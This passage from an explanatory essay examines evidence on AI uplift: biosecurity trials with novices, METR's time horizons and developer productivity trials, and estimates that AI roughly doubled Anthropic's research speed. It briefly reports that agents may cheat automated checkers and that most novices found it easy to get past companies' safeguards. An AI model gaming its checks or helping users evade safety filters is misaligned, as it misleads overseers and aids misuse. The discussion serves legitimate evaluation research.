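| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% (best model) | +7 |

As with the doctors who used GPT-4, people advised by a strong model often did worse than the model alone. In a safety assessment, the team score can therefore understate the threat, because a malicious user can simply copy the model's answer. The one positive figure is also doubtful, because a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted online, and people could search the web, while models working alone answered in a single attempt.

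The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and they did most of the question-and-answer tests. Only the other 47, who did the longer programming problems, were assigned at random. But these weaknesses can't easily explain a rise as large as 5% to 28%.

On one set of problems, AI made no clear difference. Novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The organisers had given participants the most important published paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, which is where models help most. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is only suggestive.

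The companies' safeguards apparently did little to stop these novices. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

### Smaller trials, before and since

These two studies followed several smaller ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials since 2023. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In 2024 the research organisation RAND had 15 teams play attackers, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Anthropic also found no significant difference that year in a controlled trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts.

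In 2025 Anthropic reported larger gains, of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, trials like these had about eight to ten participants, but the team score for Opus 4 contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter safeguards.

Two laboratory trials came before Active Site's results. Anthropic's had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, researchers gave ten employees a laboratory task, five with AI and five without. The group with AI tended to do better, but the pilot was underpowered, as the comparison of trials says. If, for example, four of five people succeeded with AI and one of five without it, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about one time in ten even if AI made no difference.

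Together, the trials suggest that AI helps novices far more with knowledge and planning than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. The gap may extend beyond novices. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

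### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Some people took the Active Site result as proof that benchmarks had exaggerated the danger. In their view, laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing experiments, which a chatbot cannot pass on in writing. Hong and colleagues offer a related explanation. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice, like a patient consulting a chatbot, may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

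Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models' advice was also to blame. They read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with a planning step on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last attempt, although the original analysis had counted 56 as getting this step right. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the practical part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). The original count put it at 21% (12 of 56), which made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

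The models had often given wrong advice on the planning step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and conclude that a new trial might find more uplift. That is plausible, but the prediction is based on one task, and people with a correct plan could still fail at the bench, as 17 of the 29 did.

Rodriguez and Mak work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also took part in the computer-based study. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on SecureBio scientists' roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on would-be attackers' inexperience. Active Site's trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices without AI completed one of the core tasks, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because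 it depends on tacit knowledge. But only about 6% of all participants completed all three core tasks, so inexperience was still an obstacle in 2025.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Another objection is that the trials tested the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI could help experts in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge, and that specialists would gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Someone who already works in a laboratory is also better able to spot bad advice. A commenter on *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, proposed recruiting people with doctoral or postdoctoral experience.

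A smaller uplift can matter more if it goes to people who are closer to succeeding. In an invented example, 10,000 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a successful attack, and AI doubles it. Another 50 would-be attackers are experts who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, and AI raises it by only 20%. Both changes add 0.01 to the expected number of successful attacks. No trial could measure chances this small directly, so researchers would have to use a harmless practice task. If both groups completed that task equally often without AI, researchers could easily miss the experts' 20% gain, which would be much harder to detect than the novices' doubling.

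There is some evidence on experts, all from written exercises. In OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among biologists with doctorates and 0.25 among students, and neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported a significant gain among biologists with doctorates, who scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable.

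Real cases of misuse may not involve novices. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". One report cannot show how common this is, and scientists may be easier to notice because they ask more specific questions. But the report suggests that trials limited to undergraduates leave out people relevant to misuse risk.

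It still made sense to start with novices. The companies' first thresholds describe them, they far outnumber experts, and Active Site could recruit 153 in one city. Before the trial, nobody had good evidence on how many novices would succeed with the internet alone.

### Trials that finish after the models have changed

Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, wrote that his first lesson from it was how poorly such a trial fits release schedules. AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Companies launched four new leading models while it was running. The participants' last session was in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, by which time the results described old models.

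He thinks money is a smaller obstacle than people might suppose. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is more than the $0.4 million he estimates for the virology test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The benchmarks can be run again on every new model, but he points out that models soon outscore the experts, and the benchmarks can then no longer rule out a danger. The scarce resource is people who can organise a trial well. He proposes running a trial about every six months, with several models at once, and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run in between.

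Righetti also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. He warns that a trial may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better software. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong, though he is not sure doing so would have helped. He advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters take months to develop.

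### Which way each kind of evidence errs

A benchmark gives the earliest warning of misuse risk, but it usually overstates what a novice could do in a laboratory, because an expert has already worked out the question and nobody has to carry out the answer. It can also understate the risk, because a determined user can spend days with several models, while a benchmark typically allows one attempt. A high score is a good reason to prepare safeguards, but a low score is reassuring only if the model would also be of little use to a beginner.

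Computer-based trials show what people can learn and plan with AI. They too overstate the danger if read as evidence about physical work, but they understate it for users who trust a good model more than the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did.

Laboratory trials with novices are the best evidence on hands-on work, but they probably understate the uplift from newer models and reveal little about experts. They also overstate anyone's absolute chance of success, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Tests with a handful of people can use the current model, but they can overstate or understate its uplift, and a result that is "not significant" with ten participants is very weak evidence of safety.

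Even with a precise uplift figure, a company would not know how much the risk had risen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimate is informed guesswork, but a company needs one like it before it can decide which trial result should trigger which safeguard.

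When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it treated the product as "High" in biology as a precaution, without waiting for proof, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, an article from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. This seems right when a benchmark can no longer rule the danger out, because the main harm of unnecessary filters is that they block some questions from honest scientists, and the company can relax them if a later trial finds little uplift. Righetti accepts a similar delay in testing for models that stay on a company's own servers, provided that misuse in the meantime is unlikely. But a developer cannot tighten the safeguards on copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so models that anyone can download need a trial before release.

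## 2025 to 2026: coding agents alone and programmers who use them

METR, the nonprofit where Righetti works, measures AI at programming in two ways. It estimates the length of the tasks that coding agents can complete alone, and it runs trials of programmers working with and without AI. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write, run and fix code. In early 2025 the two sets of results were hard to reconcile. Agents could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, yet experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when METR let them use AI.

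### Timing people to grade machines

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. The calculation in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has three steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
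2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results. METR's staff then review attempts in which the agent may have cheated the checker.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's results and reads off the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour one. This is the same kind of curve as Elo's for chess, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating.

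The people in the first step only supply the scale. METR reports the time horizon in hours of human work, but it is a machine-only score because nobody helps the agent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish much faster than people on tasks they can do. They also don't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

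The hours also reflect how long tasks take professionals who are new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an established employee does in a day.

### From one hour to twenty-seven

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR added GPT-5 to its chart that August. Claude Opus 4.5, added in December, had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher.

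METR then began to run out of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but this soon proved too few. A METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

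In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Growth from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, but the 1-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tasks, so comparing them is a poor check on METR's estimate.

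A program can check the answers to all of these tasks. METR also tried models on work that needs judgement, with weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it, though the bar was presumably modest if no design was useful.

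Even in programming, passing an automatic check is easier than producing code that someone wants. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, an agent succeeds if its change passes the project's tests. METR's *Notes* reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes written by recent agents. The score therefore overstates how much of an agent's work is ready to use. It also does not measure how much more would be usable after a short conversation with a maintainer, because the benchmark does not let anyone ask for corrections.

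In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that misses this standard can still save an employee a good deal of time, so the result is evidence only against replacing the employee with the model.

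Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, quantified the gap between tests and work by comparing data from inside OpenAI and Google with task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which relied on models' scores on Epoch's index instead of direct timings. But Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks the company's employees assigned than on METR's original ones, so at least part of the gap is real.

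METR has stated most of these limits itself, but the chart remains popular. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting it on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The time horizon is good evidence about which self-contained, checkable tasks a firm could hand to an agent. It is much weaker evidence about whole occupations, and it doesn't measure how much a programmer gains from using an agent.

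### Sixteen programmers who thought they were faster

METR tested that gain directly between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long the work took.

The trial fixes the task and compares the time, L, that a person needs to finish it, whereas the notation so far has fixed L and compared results. Developers needed 19% more time with AI, so a job that would take 60 minutes without it took about 71. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so a slowdown is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

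The developers thought AI had made them roughly 20% faster, when it had actually slowed them down. They overestimated the time it saved them by about 40 percentage points. Licklider had only his own log to go on in 1957, and this result is a reason to distrust such self-reports, including favourable ones from people who use AI all day.

The slowdown is compatible with a one-hour time horizon. METR's paid professionals were new to each task, while the developers were working on software they knew. A repair that takes a newcomer an hour might take the software's maintainer 15 minutes, and explaining the problem to an AI system and checking its answer could take most of that time. Projects also have standards for style and documentation that automatic tests don't check. As with diagnosis, a tool that would greatly help a beginner may hinder an expert.

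Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects. The 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
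| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR does not trust either of the later estimates, and both intervals include zero. Taken at face value, the estimate for the original developers would mean that AI had gone from slowing them down to speeding them up, since 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast.

### The disappearing human-only score

More developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, which the study required for half of their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

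The missing tasks were therefore the ones on which developers expected AI to help most. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to the group without AI, and one finished none of those. Others started an agent and worked on something else while it ran, so they could not say how long the first task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped up these developers by more than the raw figures indicate, but that the experiment is very weak evidence of how much.

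A hypothetical week shows what the trial could miss. Without AI, a programmer spends 40 hours making ten repairs that take four hours each. With AI, each repair takes 3.6 hours, so all ten take 36. The programmer uses the remaining four hours to build two dashboards, pages that display a project's data. Each dashboard takes two hours with an agent but would take 20 by hand, which would be impractical.

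If the programmer submits only repairs to a trial, the researchers will find that AI saves 10% of the time, a speed-up of 1.1. But the whole week's work would have taken 80 hours by hand, so by that count AI has doubled the programmer's speed. An employer wants to know how much more value the week produced, and neither number quite measures that, because without AI the programmer would have built no dashboards. If a dashboard is worth as much as a repair, the week produced twelve units of value instead of ten, or 1.2 times as much.

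In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes between uplift on the old tasks, uplift on the new tasks and uplift in value. These can differ a great deal when people change what they do. The direction of the bias in the late-2025 trial therefore depends on which of these the estimate is meant to measure. The estimate is probably too low for the time saved on everything developers now do, but it could be much closer to the change in the value of their work.

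Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI affected their work, rather than timing them. The typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. On one of the questions about value, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

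These answers deserve some scepticism. The figure of 1.3 for March 2025 falls within the period when METR's trial found a slowdown, although the people and the work were different. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR examined seven respondents who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

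But the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. People don't usually offer that much for something useless, though nobody actually had to pay, and an employer might get more of the benefit than the worker. The survey is reasonable evidence that most of these workers found AI valuable by early 2026, but poor evidence for any particular multiple.

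A person's score without AI used to be easy to measure. Licklider and Engelbart's contemporaries could all work without a computer, and the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial could diagnose patients without GPT-4. In programming, f(0, L) is becoming hard to measure because few people will work without AI, and those who agree to are probably unusual. This score may also fall if programmers who rely on agents lose practice, as may have happened to the Polish doctors who used AI for colonoscopies.

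METR has considered several ways around the problem. It could pay more and run shorter, more intensive experiments, but it notes that trials may keep getting more expensive as the work people must do by hand grows relative to the work with AI. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the experiment would need more people to detect the same effect. Researchers can also study records of real work, as METR's Amy Deng did with 5,305 transcripts of staff using the agent Claude Code to look for an upper limit on productivity gains. Transcripts are plentiful, but they record only work done with AI, so somebody still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

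### Comparing a new model with an old one

Another option is to let every participant use AI. METR did this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. All participants had to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.) METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed each of them eight hours of active work.

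People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR calls this a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8). In the notation, f(K, 4.4 hours) with Fable 5 equals f(K, 8 hours) with Opus 4.6.

Setting the task for participants removes two faults of the earlier trial. Developers can't hold back the jobs that suit AI, and a computer can measure how fast the script runs, so everyone is judged by the same standard. Developers also have less reason to refuse to take part, because neither group has to give up AI. Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 followed the same logic for biology.

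The pilot measures how much faster people work with a newer model than with an older one. Their total speedup over people with no AI also depends on how much the older model helps. If people with Opus 4.6 work twice as fast on this task as people with no AI, those with Fable 5 work about 3.6 times as fast as people with no AI. If Opus 4.6 instead slows people down by 10%, the figure for Fable 5 is only about 1.6. A series of such comparisons could therefore track progress for years without showing how much AI adds in total.

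A speed-up for the team also doesn't show how much the person contributes. Fable 5 may have made people more effective, or it may have done most of the job while they watched. With a fixed task, evaluators can easily investigate this by running each model alone on the same script. *Cyborg evals* proposes doing something close to this regularly.

The figure of 1.8 also comes from one rather favourable task. Making a script faster gives an agent a clear number to improve and lets it try many changes quickly, whereas choosing which experiment is worth running does not. METR published the result as a research note, a format it reserves for unpolished work that has had less review. The result shows that the method is workable and is reasonable evidence that people get more from newer models on this kind of job. The gain for research as a whole could be much smaller. METR examined that larger question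 at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What people finish when they choose the work

Companies that sell AI can see far more work than any trial covers. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that Claude succeeds at longer tasks in conversations than in automated calls. In a conversation, a person reads Claude's answers and can correct them or add information, whereas in an automated call a company's software sends the request and receives the answer, usually with nobody guiding Claude.

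Some of the difference probably reflects what humans contribute on real work. But users also pick tasks that suit the AI, as Kulveit and colleagues pointed out, and this alone could produce a gap.

Suppose Claude can complete 30 of every 100 eight-hour tasks. Experienced users have a fair idea which ones, so they bring it only 40 of the 100, including 25 of the 30 it can do. They see it succeed at 25 out of 40, or 63%. By the usual definition, its time horizon in conversations would be longer than eight hours, even though it would fail at 70% of eight-hour tasks chosen at random. The users in this example help Claude only by choosing the tasks.

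Firms select tasks for automated calls differently. A firm writes its software once and then sends thousands of similar requests, so it can't judge case by case whether Claude is likely to succeed. Firms may also prefer to automate short, repetitive steps and leave long, unusual jobs to employees who work with Claude in conversation. Either practice would widen the gap even if people's guidance were no more helpful. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to take one set of tasks and randomly choose which ones a person guides.

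The index is therefore good evidence of what people already accomplish with a deployed model, which a benchmark of unaided agents can understate. It does not reliably measure how far a model would get with an arbitrary task, or how much the user contributed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how far AI's effect on writing code carries through to published software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%.

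A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Programmers whose coding activity rises by 180% produce 2.8 times as much code in the same time. Let s be the share of the work behind a release that consists of coding, and suppose that the rest, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and dealing with users, goes no faster than before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / 2.8)

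This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36, so the two findings would be consistent if coding made up a little over a third of the work. The real share may be different, because 180% is the highest of the increases and some of the extra activity may be code that nobody needed. Under the same assumption, an agent that wrote all the code instantly would raise releases by only about 56%, unless it also sped up the other 64% of the work.

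This is the main reason that a time horizon of 27 hours doesn't translate directly into software that people can use. An agent can get much better at the part METR tests while the rest of the work still moves only as fast as a human can review it. When code takes little effort to produce, a person may add more by spending an extra hour choosing the right project or catching a bad change than by spending it programming.

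Releases are closer to what users receive than lines of code are, but they can also increase without much benefit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that downloads did not rise to match releases. New software takes time to attract users, so some of the benefit may come later, but programmers may also be using AI to publish software that few people want.

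## 2026: an AI company and its models measured as one system

AI companies use coding agents to develop their next models. If the agents help researchers work faster, the company gets a more capable model sooner, and that model may speed up the research again, whereas a bank whose programmers work faster just gets more software.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains why this speed matters for risk. Dangerous abilities could arrive before the defences against them, partly because safety is harder to measure than capability and so may be harder to speed up. Governments already take years to respond to a new technology, and they would have less time. The company's staff would have more code and experiments to review, and each decision could have larger consequences. Automation could also help with oversight, since agents leave detailed logs that people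 can audit, and researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for checking.

All these effects could begin while people still take part in every project. The risk depends on how fast researchers and models together produce the next model, and that speed can change a great deal before any model can do a researcher's whole job.

### Ruling out replacement

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the reasoning. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, so the company considered the risk low for the time being. The model had scored so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could not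 rule out much, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and reported that none thought so.

In its May 2026 review, METR objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of the research. No model would have replaced the researchers, but AI could still progress far faster and bring the same dangers as full automation.

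The same 16 people in the survey also reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, according to the AI education company SmarterX. The average was 152%, which would mean working about two and a half times as fast. METR distrusts such estimates because the programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. But if Anthropic trusted its staff to judge whether a model could replace a colleague, it had as much reason to ask what their productivity estimates implied.

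METR also found faults in how Anthropic had asked about replacement. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought replacement had a 40% chance would have counted as ruling it out. Anthropic also questioned again the five people who first gave a less reassuring answer, but not the others, and one of the five never directly answered the question.

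METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of that missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR wrote a second version of its review that reflected these changes but kept the objection about acceleration. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. The focus on replacement had weakened Anthropic's argument but had not led to the wrong conclusion about this model.

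### A threshold for speed

By August, Anthropic was publicly estimating how much AI sped up its research. In its second Risk Report, the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products.

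That factor matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that also contains its thresholds for biological weapons. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the July 2026 version. It has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
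2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A company could cross this threshold with people involved in every experiment. If Anthropic crossed it, version 3.0 of the policy would have the company pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but would not oblige it to stop.

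Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the unpublished version of the August report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so "roughly two" would have been a fairer public summary.

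METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". That threshold is presumably the doubling. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

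### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published this review on 5 November 2026 alongside a much larger investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data and metrics, computing use, staff numbers and forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

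According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would have surprised it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

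Models still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". A test of whether a model could do that work alone would therefore still have been reassuring, while the company may already have been progressing twice as fast. This supports the claim of distortion better than the February report does.

Outsiders cannot check most of the case for the doubling. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It disclosed that one team member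 had declined a job offer from the company, and that METR might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

### From the models' scores to the company's speed

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index built by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on AI evaluation. The method, item response theory, gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. A common form of the curve is

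expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a controls how sharply scores rise with capability. This is the same kind of curve as the one behind Elo ratings and METR's time horizons.

Suppose a is 0.1, and one benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and another 172. A model that scores 90% on the first and a model that scores 50% on the second both have a capability of about 172. So the index can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the two tests.

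The curve also shows why the index becomes unreliable when models score too high. With the same numbers, a rise from 50% to 51% on a benchmark adds 0.4 points of capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% adds 7. The commentator dprkay, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), puts the recent trend in METR's graph at about 29 points a year, so the effect of a few faulty questions on scores near the top of a test could look like three months of progress. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to 100%.

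Each model's AECI score measures what the model does alone. How fast the scores rise is closer to a measure of the whole team, because researchers, existing models and computers together produce each new model. METR therefore used tests of machines working alone to estimate how fast a company of people and machines was working.

| Analysis of the index | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
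|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| One sudden jump, then a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 times |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Those models also made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, which readers could not have seen from public releases.

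To calculate what AI added to the company's speed, METR would also have needed to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI, which nobody tested. METR compared the company with its own past, but Anthropic had also hired many people, which one researcher thought was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. The 80% is METR's judgement about how much of the increase to credit to AI. If speed rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the company would have reached 1.2 without it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

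The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also attributes an earlier acceleration in three of four measures to reasoning models.

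This explanation fits METR's view that AI was not the only cause in late 2025. It is harder to weigh against METR's October 2026 view because Anthropic redacted much of the relevant evidence. A benefit from new training methods might level off, while help from AI should grow as models improve, so another year of scores may distinguish the two effects.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That is a reasonable reading of a central estimate of two, but the comparison is not exact because Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much as its baseline, while METR used a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The company would also fall slightly short of the threshold if AI alone had to account for the doubling.

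### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI doubled the company's progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold, because models improve through both better software and more computing power. Suppose each accounted for half of the earlier progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

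Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling that speed through labour alone then takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

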